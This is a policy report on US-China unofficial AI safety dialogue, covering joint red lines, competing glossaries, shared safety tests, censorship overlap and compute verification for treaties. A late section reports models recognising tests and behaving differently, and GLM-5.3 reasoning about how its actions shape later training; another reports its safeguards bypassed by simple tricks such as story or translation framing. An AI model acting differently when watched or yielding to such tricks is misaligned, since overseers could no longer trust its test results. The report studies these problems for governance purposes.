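| Shanghai, July 2025 | Make developers show that a model is safe before release, and agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a threat to all countries, and work together to prevent them |

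Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

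The London statement deals mainly with misuse. The scientists met at the Royal Society, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their text in Chinese and English. They predicted that people and groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. Among other things, they proposed that:

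- governments and developers should set levels of hacking ability that trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises
- developers should check users' identities before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities
- countries should share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks
- developers of open models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data
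- companies that make DNA to order should have to screen their orders

None of the five statements calls for limits on political speech. The Oxford text comes closest, briefly mentioning convincing misinformation. But the London scientists recommend filtering training data and training models to refuse requests, which Chinese companies also do to keep out forbidden political content. Their text could be read as supporting such censorship if it didn't specify what to filter.

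The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently. The English footnote describes them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote describes them as people or groups acting without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology or money. A dissident who used AI to write pamphlets would fit the Chinese definition more easily than the English one, though this matters less because the rest of the statement is about cyberattacks and pathogens. The English version also says that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably because of a translation error.

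### Two glossaries instead of one

The Brookings and CISS teams noticed early on that they were using the same terms differently. They chose to write separate glossaries that readers could compare, rather than common definitions like those American and Russian experts had once written for cyber terms. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", in Munich in February 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions their governments had published and didn't look for a compromise.

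Both sides published their first glossaries that August and then turned to terms about risk. At another meeting in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 proposed terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The table compares four entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since expanded, with the corresponding entries in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

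| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator could override them | "Unacceptable" ones are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human prediction |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions and can judge whether an attack is lawful; the weapon is tested and its users are trained | People confirm critical steps, such as checking the target and launching the strike |
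| Transparency | How much people can find out about an AI system | People can understand how a system works, but this must not harm national interests |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | A system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene |

The difference over weapons matters most. If the two governments banned "autonomous weapons" under the American definition, they would have to give up many systems that an operator can still switch off. If they banned only the weapons China calls unacceptable, even a drone that selects its targets without human input would be legal if an operator could switch it off.

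The definitions of loss of control are closer, but the Chinese one is broader. An ordinary malfunction could count as loss of control, since a faulty system doesn't follow its intended goals. Li Qiang, the professor of military law who wrote the Chinese entry, also includes a warning from TC260's framework about terrorists using AI to learn how to make weapons. Most Western researchers would call that misuse. Li's remedies include filters that keep a model's output "compliant", which in China includes complying with political rules.

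The American glossary is also politically ambiguous. It describes trustworthy AI as built to align with "core values in society", wording that the Chinese regulator, with its "core socialist values", could accept.

The glossaries do not resolve these differences, but negotiators can use them to see where disagreements are likely. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the work on terminology in 2023, told China Daily that the purpose was "understanding why we define things differently". A definition vague enough to suit both sides would have hidden their differences over autonomous weapons.

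### What Chinese participants disagree with

In February 2026, the teams discussed how criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI. CISS published six Chinese essays on the subject the next month, in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). Xiao Qian writes there that experts in different countries now broadly agree on three points:

- Disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term dangers.
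- An attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is less likely but would be far worse.
- Humans must keep meaningful control.

Xiao writes that they still disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's intentions or by its effect on the whole system. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a virus but nobody is known to want to make one, the risk looks small judged by intentions but large judged by effects.

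Xiao connects this with the move in Western countries from "AI safety" to "AI security", and argues that it has weakened international cooperation. The distinction is hard to express in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xiao literally writes that the British government renamed its AI *anquan* institute the AI *anquan* institute, and only the English name in brackets shows what changed. Elsewhere Xiao translates "AI security" with a word closer to "securitisation", the treatment of more and more subjects as matters of national security.

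Xiao asks governments to define clearly which AI risks really concern national security, so that the label doesn't crowd out cooperation. This is good advice, but Xiao applies it only to Britain and the United States. It applies at least as well to China, whose national security law puts the regime first.

In another essay, Li Qiang uses "non-state actor" in its widest sense, to include companies, universities and campaigning organisations as well as terrorists. Li's examples of misuse include attempts to split the country and to influence government decisions, and Li lists Chinese laws as remedies, including the 2023 rules on chatbots. On this reading, a human rights group that used AI to argue for Tibetan independence would be misusing it. An American official who agreed to cooperate against "misuse by non-state actors" would presumably be thinking of groups such as ransomware gangs.

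### Which topics look most promising?

Siddiqui and colleagues looked more systematically for overlap between the two countries' views. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. They extracted 430 passages, sorted them by risk and by method of governance, and rated the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material showed agreement, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

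| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, poor performance in unusual conditions, systems nobody can explain | Model evaluations, attacks by testers, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, controls on inputs, pilot schemes |

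Agreement is strongest on the least controversial subjects. Almost everyone wants AI to be reliable, so a dialogue on reliability would be easy to hold but might not change much. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that talks are not necessarily most valuable where the two sides already agree. Their first recommendation is that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, although the overlap on dangerous capabilities was only moderate.

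The eight risks in the ranking do not include political content, the subject on which the governments differ most, so it could not be scored. The difference still appears in the details. For example, a Chinese state research academy tested models for information on hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. American officials were more concerned with whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. A Chinese model that refused to name a poison might therefore pass China's tests without anyone measuring how much it could help someone carry out a poisoning.

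The ranking has other weaknesses. Two of the researchers settled the ratings by discussion, without a formal check on how consistently the team had sorted the passages. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. The lead author also works for the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the scientists' dialogues and so has an interest in finding topics for them. The ranking is a sensible guide to where to start, but it is old.

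### Did the ideas reach governments?

Participants usually cite the nuclear statement as their biggest success. At the Brookings event, Kahl said that the teams had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and were proud that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima. Forrest, who was paying for the talks, went further and traced the statement to the glossary.

Forrest's version is hard to believe, because the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions and both glossaries came out less than three months before the Lima meeting. Kahl's version is more plausible, but the United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon, so American officials didn't need persuading. The talks could still have helped by showing them that China might agree, or by giving Chinese officials time to get used to the idea. No Chinese official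 seems to have confirmed this publicly, and the White House's account of the meeting mentioned the official AI talks but not the unofficial ones.

The two teams also discussed non-state actors before the governments did. In May 2026, three months after the Munich meeting, Geopolitechs quoted an American official who said the planned government talks would cover ways to keep AI models away from such groups. But Anthropic had announced Mythos in the meantime, and the model's hacking ability gave officials plenty of reason to worry, regardless of what the two teams had discussed.

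The evidence that the scientists influenced Chinese rules is weaker still. The short-lived warning in TC260's content standard closely resembles the Beijing red lines, but the committee published it a month before the scientists met and had dropped it two months after the meeting. The committee may have drawn on the same research as the scientists, but the scientists' joint statement didn't persuade the committee to keep the passage.

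The phrase "global public good" has been more successful, though its meaning has changed. The scientists in Venice used it to argue that everyone benefits when AI becomes safer. A year later, in an article for Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting described it as China's own message and said it challenges Western dominance because it implies that a few countries should not monopolise decisions about risk.

Track II participants may be most useful for working out details that governments have not had time to address. In the June 2026 essays, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that a channel for military AI incidents should only establish whether a strange event is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. Each side would quickly report when the event happened, what it affected, how sure it was of the cause and what it had done to contain it. The two governments have published nothing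 so specific about their own incident channel.

### Do the participants speak for anyone?

CISS has connections to the Chinese government. It lists the foreign, science and finance ministries among those that commission research from it, but not the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of State Security, which matter more for content control and political security. An idea that CISS supports could therefore reach Chinese diplomats fairly easily and still be rejected by the people who run the censorship system.

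The American participants have a similar problem. Kahl has no authority to speak for the Trump administration.

Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October 2026 that official dialogue matters a lot because it has Beijing's approval, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xiao Qian accepted at the 2025 event that political tension had limited what the unofficial talks could achieve, but said they had built trust and understanding among the experts. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, sees them as a supplement that keeps communication going and may eventually support official talks. Qi is more confident and writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impacts", but adds that their ideas still have to get past bureaucratic barriers.

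The more modest claims about these dialogues are easier to defend. The experts kept talking when their governments were not, and doing so cost little. That is worthwhile even if they never changed an official text.

### Leaving censorship off the agenda

The participants have mostly avoided arguing about what chatbots may say about the Communist Party. Qi defends this approach in the March essays, writing that cooperation should deal with specific dangers and doesn't require agreement on political values or models of development. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, adds that misuse by non-state actors is a relatively technical subject that involves little ideology.

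Critics can answer that this makes China's idea of safety look more like everyone else's than it is. An expert who praises Chinese work on "AI safety" after a friendly discussion of viruses may help make the whole system respectable, including the banks of political questions. Li's broad definition of non-state actors also suggests that a seemingly harmless term can bring politics back into the discussion.

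Qi's method still seems right for talks about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese academics have no power to relax censorship, and demanding that China relax it would probably end the meetings without helping anyone there to speak more freely. The method works only if participants describe the dangers precisely, as they did in the Beijing red lines. "No AI system should help to design a biological weapon" leaves much less room for censorship than "prevent misuse by non-state actors".

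Some Chinese participants want to bring content in. Dong Ting complains in the June essays that disinformation "has barely entered the conversation" and comes up mainly when one country accuses the other. Dong proposes three steps:

- During a major incident involving AI-generated material, the two governments would take a few hours to consult before responding politically.
- They would make their technical labels compatible, so that each could trace where the other's AI-generated images came from.
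- Each country would publish more of its authoritative records in a form that AI models can read.

Dong says the aim is stability "not truth itself", and the first two steps fit that aim. Officials could delay an angry response to a fake video without agreeing on what people may say about Taiwan. The third step is riskier because each government would decide which of its records were authoritative. The Chinese government would supply its own account of the killings at Tiananmen, and foreign chatbots might learn to repeat it.

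## Whether rival governments can share safety tests and technical standards

Governments that disagree about what makes AI safe could still share much of the work of testing it. Testers can use much the same methods to question a model and score its answers about Taiwan as about nerve gas, and Chinese and Western developers already use many of the same methods. But some tests would reveal secrets, and better ways of controlling a model can also make censorship easier.

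### The four parts of a test

A safety test consists of a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model and marking its answers, a threshold at which the model fails, and a consequence for failing. Governments can agree on some of these parts without agreeing on the rest.

| Part | China's content test | A test for help with biological weapons | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
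| Procedure | People and software mark samples of answers | Testers try hard to get help from the model, then mark what it gives them | Mostly |
| Questions | Subversion, discrimination, privacy and other subjects | How to obtain, grow or spread a pathogen | Political ones no, dangerous ones only in part |
| Threshold | At least 90% of answers acceptable | Substantial help to a beginner | Only for dangers that both recognise |
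| Consequence | The company may be unable to launch | More safeguards, a delay or no release | Each government would probably decide for itself |

A good example of a procedure that rivals could share is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network brings together AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to:

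- write down in advance what the test is meant to measure
- adjust their instructions to the model on one set of questions, and report results only from another set that they did not look at while adjusting
- run each question several times
- compare a sample of the marks with human judgements, if another AI model does the marking
- keep full records and state how uncertain the results are

This guidance applies whatever the questions are about. A Chinese official could follow it when testing for forbidden remarks about Taiwan, and a British official when testing for hacking skills. The guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do, so governments would need further rules for tests that try to break through a model's safeguards.

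A shared testing procedure would make foreign test results easier to understand. If a Chinese laboratory reports that its model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, an American reader needs to know whether the testers allowed one attempt or a hundred, and whether they switched off the safeguards.

Political questions would stay national because governments disagree about the right answers. Questions about weapons and hacking would often stay secret because publishing them could help criminals and let developers train their models to pass the tests. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive question sets and details of how they got past a model's safeguards.

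### Average behaviour and the worst case

The two kinds of test also need different statistics. The network suggests using averages to measure typical performance, as China's content test does, and worst-case figures to assess risk. If a model gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 questions, a tester can be 95% confident that the model's true rate on such questions is between about 91% and 95%, which is above the Chinese pass mark.

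That is a reasonable way to find out whether a chatbot usually behaves as the regulator wants. But if the 1,000 questions were requests for help with a nerve agent, the same score would mean the model had helped 70 times, and a terrorist might need only one useful answer.

A model with a perfect test score may still comply with some dangerous requests. Suppose testers make 500 such requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 500 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails no more than about 0.6% of the time, or once in 167 requests. If criminals then made 10,000 similar requests, about 60 could succeed.

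There is a handy approximation for tests without any failures, which is to divide three by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all without failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real users will do. Testers would learn much less from five hundred rewordings of the same ten questions. Attackers also look for a weak point and then keep using it, so their requests aren't random.

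Testers who want to know what a model can do have to search for its best performance. For example, a model that solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts looks weak on average, but it has an 87% chance of solving the task at least once in 100 tries, and a hacker can often make that many attempts.

Tests on weapons and tests on politics should not share a single pass mark. A 90% mark is far too lenient for weapons, and allowing no political errors would push companies to make chatbots that refuse to discuss politics. A joint standard could require testers to report both the average and the worst result they found, and let each government decide which matters for a given subject.

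### The same techniques for both aims

Developers control what models say with a fairly small set of techniques, most of which work for any subject. In refusal training, for example, a developer collects requests the model should decline and trains it on examples of good and bad answers. CAICT, the research academy of China's industry ministry, recommends training first on a small set of well-chosen safe answers, then on pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the model learns the difference. A company could use the same software whether the pairs were about explosives or the Tiananmen killings.

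| Technique | Use against dangerous misuse | Use for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | The model declines to discuss Tiananmen |
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes details of dangerous pathogens | The developer removes foreign news reports |
| Output filters | A program blocks an answer that contains malicious code | A program blocks an answer that praises a banned group |
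| Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker | Testers look for tricks that produce weapons advice | Testers look for tricks that produce criticism of the Party |
| Labels on AI output | Viewers learn that a video of a military order is fake | Police find the maker of a satirical video, if the label identifies the user |

This overlap lets engineers in Beijing and San Francisco have useful conversations about safety while working to different rules. It also means that outsiders cannot tell from a company's methods what it is trying to prevent, so they have to look at the questions and examples it uses.

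### Would shared research help censors?

Critics of cooperation can object that sharing safety research with China would improve its censorship. Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer from a chatbot by presenting their question as part of a story or a translation exercise. Western researchers want to stop these tricks because criminals use them to get help with weapons and hacking. If the researchers found and shared a reliable way to do so, Chinese companies could use it to block one of the ways their own users can still get around censorship.

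The objection is sound for this kind of research but weaker against sharing in general. Pan and Xu found that Chinese developers could already make their models refuse many political questions. Western laboratories also publish much of their work, and CAICT cites a good deal of it, so ending official cooperation would keep little from Chinese engineers. Some safety work would hardly help a censor, such as a test of whether a model helps beginners grow a virus, or a standard form for reporting accidents.

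Withholding research also carries a risk, because weak safeguards on a Chinese model can harm people elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's own models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had also found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking for an open model.

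Research on refusals that users cannot get around would be the most useful kind to a censor, but it is also what GLM-5.3 seems to need most. Developers of open models could partly avoid this problem by removing dangerous material from the data before training, which may also work better because users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. A shared list of what to remove could be limited to subjects such as pathogens and attack code. It would teach Chinese companies little about censorship, since they already screen their training data for political content.

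The United States has shared safety technology with an authoritarian rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The devices could also have strengthened Soviet leaders' control over their own forces, but an unauthorised launch would have been much worse for Americans than that.

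### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues focus more on secrets and strategic advantage, and do not discuss censorship. They consider four risks of cooperation. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They judge each risk for four areas of research.

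| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

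Protocols are best suited to sharing between rival governments because they mostly contain common knowledge. They include company safety plans, rules for protecting a model from theft and definitions of an AI incident.

Governments could split an incident-reporting protocol in the same way as a test. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Chinese guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents with generative AI into ten categories and four severity levels. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Rival governments could adopt one severity scale and one set of deadlines for the incidents they both recognise, while each keeps its own longer list of incidents at home.

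Governments and companies can misuse protocols to promote their own interests. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, to prevent countries from protecting their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese organisations have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that China has then enforced them on foreign companies. They consider such misuse the exception. Still, negotiators would have good reason to keep terms such as "harmful information" out of an international AI standard.

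**Verification** research studies how to check claims that developers or governments have made about, for example, how much computing power they used. Checking a specific claim can reveal less than an open-ended inspection, though inspectors might still learn about equipment and security systems.

**Infrastructure** ranges from software to large shared computers. A rival could use a shared computer to train a dangerous model, or tamper with it. General software for running tests is much less risky. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot) are already available to everyone.

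**Evaluations** are harder to share because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also make it more useful. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved earlier models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may also require knowledge of a country's own weak points.

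Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with subjects that expose fewer secrets, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This would be difficult for the United States and China because they disagree about what is false, for example on Taiwan. They agree much more about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but tests in those areas are the most sensitive. The best subjects for joint evaluations are probably more ordinary problems, such as whether a model invents medical facts, leaks personal data or follows an attacker's instructions.

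These ratings are expert judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so Chinese officials might rate some of the risks differently. The paper also shows that researchers often cooperate despite the rivalry. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

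### International standards and joint tests

American and Chinese experts both take part in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The ISO/IEC 42001 standard, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it identifies, assesses and responds to risks. CAICT cites it alongside the American government's framework for managing AI risk and treats their requirements as similar.

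Rival governments can agree on ISO/IEC 42001 because it leaves the difficult decisions to its users. It contains no list of forbidden answers and no limit on hacking ability, so a company could follow it while working mainly to prevent political criticism or mainly to prevent cyberattacks. This also makes the standard vague, and CAICT notes that developers struggle to turn such abstract requirements into practical steps. ISO and IEC have also published standards for encryption equipment, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a useful precedent because governments could share the requirements while keeping their own designs secret.

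The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, from May 2025, sorted AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. Chinese and Western scientists could agree on it because it lists problems to study and doesn't commit anyone to a test, a threshold or a delay in releasing a model.

The governments in the evaluation network have gone further and run tests together. They began in late 2024, when the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had American, British and Singaporean teams test one of Meta's Llama models on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams recorded their settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers, and compared Inspect with Project Moonshot. Governments that distrust each other could sensibly start this way,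 because they can find out why their results differ without revealing anything about weapons.

Later exercises dealt with safety more directly. For *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the network examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a test of AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

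China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. When the network started in November 2024, China had no single counterpart to the members' institutes, and the American government had convened the group. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had removed both "safety" and "institutes" from its name. A name about measurement might suit Chinese officials better than one about safety, but political cooperation has not become easier. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American centre CAISI, said that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

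Chinese testers can use the network's guidance, because it is public, but they have no say in writing it and no practice in running tests with its members. The network could invite a Chinese laboratory to join an exercise on agents that leak data or commit fraud, without admitting China as a full member or sharing any test questions about weapons. Chinese experts would be especially helpful in testing models in Chinese.

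### Chinese promises and practice

Some of the clearest evidence of shared aims is a framework for managing extreme risks, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. Zhang and colleagues explain that it has two levels of warning for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its further development or release.

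One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. To test for this, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question sets that American researchers helped to create. Rival countries can therefore share even test questions when both sides recognise the danger and the questions are safe to publish. The laboratory offers its framework for other developers to follow, but they are not required to do so.

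Chinese companies have made broader promises. The China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework of July 2025, which IT Home (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English, updates the pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024. Companies promise to set "realistic" limits on risk, take precautions with open models, prevent misuse in high-risk situations and have red teams attack their models before release. The text doesn't mention political content, loss of control or any specific threshold.

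Companies have published much less than these promises might suggest. CAICT reports that 18 companies described their safety practices in July 2025. But Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published risk evaluation results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework, and none had done so. Western companies have a mixed record too. Eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promise had not kept it, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

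Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. They cite the pass marks in the national content standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set numerical requirements. This is somewhat encouraging, but those marks apply to the content a model produces, and a limit on its capabilities would burden China's best developers more.

Moonshot, one of those developers, voluntarily accepted a small burden by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model for anyone to download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company acted amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

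Moonshot's decision had no obvious connection to political content, and the company gave up some performance to reduce a danger that American officials also worry about. The effect was modest because the previous model had scored only 33%. Zhipu took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed the downloadable version by about two weeks because of cybersecurity risks, which gives defenders some time to prepare but does not make the model safer.

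### Models that suspect a test

All these tests depend on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. This is becoming harder to assume, because models can recognise tests more often and may behave better during them.

Recognising a safety test can also make a model behave less safely. OpenAI found that a model might correctly recognise a test but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. In some cases the models' reasoning was so convoluted that researchers could not tell whether the models had identified the situation as a test.

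In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a related habit that the safety lab Apollo Research found in GLM-5.3, which occasionally reasons about how its present actions could affect its later training. The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the tasks did not mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its reasoning attributed to its developers. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over and then pursue them. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of training that rewards a model for good results, a method Western companies also use.

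This is a problem for Chinese censors as much as for Western safety researchers. A model that recognised the CAC's questions could give approved answers during the test and different ones to the public. Both governments therefore have a reason to support research on tests that models cannot recognise. CAICT already recommends several methods that it credits to Western organisations:

- mislead the model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, an approach it takes from Anthropic and others
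- disguise tests for dangerous abilities as ordinary tasks, as Apollo Research has proposed
- monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers, as OpenAI and LASR Labs suggest

Governments could add a rule to a shared procedure requiring testers to report every case in which a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, as the network already recommends. The rule would miss cases in which a model detects the test but its output doesn't mention it. If a model refuses 500 dangerous requests after detecting the test, the 0.6% limit on its failure rate applies only to similar tests, and the rate with real users could be much higher.

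## Whether compliance can be checked without agreeing on what safety means

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power, because inspectors could count the chips in a data centre even if rival governments disagree about whether a chatbot's answer about Taiwan is safe. Developers have so far needed thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and these chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories.

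*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that a country uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no large collection of undeclared ones.

### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that a typical AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run at the limit would take about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. The run would use 0.2% of that total.

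| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Satellites can usually find it |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Much harder to find |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |

The last column relies on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW boundary comes from a single study of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government that hides a site would make this harder.

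A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the forbidden run would take about 290 days.

Finding a large data centre doesn't prove that anyone has broken the agreement. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even at an AI data centre, an inspector still needs to know what the chips are being used for, because they may be running an existing model for customers instead of training a new one.

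### Seven ways to check

| Method | What the inspector observes | Secrets at risk | Maturity | Does it need a definition of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Number, owner and location of chips | A country's total computing power | Usable now for large sites | No |
| Data-centre inspection | Buildings, chips and cables | Equipment, layout and security | Long used for nuclear sites, new to AI | No |
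| Power monitoring | Electricity use | Type and timing of work | Site totals now; details only in the laboratory | No |
| Chips that record their work | Coded traces of the model in memory | Little, unless someone breaks the protection | Not yet secure against a determined state | Only if the rule does |
| Cryptographic proof of a training run | Evidence that the declared data and settings produced the model | Little in theory | Unsolved for the largest runs | Only if the rule does |
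| Joint testing | The model's answers and actions | Its abilities and weak points | In use among friendly governments | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know | Potentially anything | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Only if the rule does |

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add customs records and large payments to the evidence that can be used for **chip counts**. Counting is also easier because one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of those chips. But a count would have to begin with millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for some 30 simultaneous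 runs like the one above.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registers, physical inspection and power monitoring highly for use in a treaty because they resemble the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Power monitoring could show whether chips are training a model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test in which a sensor on one chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector that had learned only from permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

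That result is impressive for a single chip running a small model, but at the same false-alarm rate, separate sensors on 32,000 chips would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that an operator could blind the detector by secretly training a model while the inspector recorded the permitted work.

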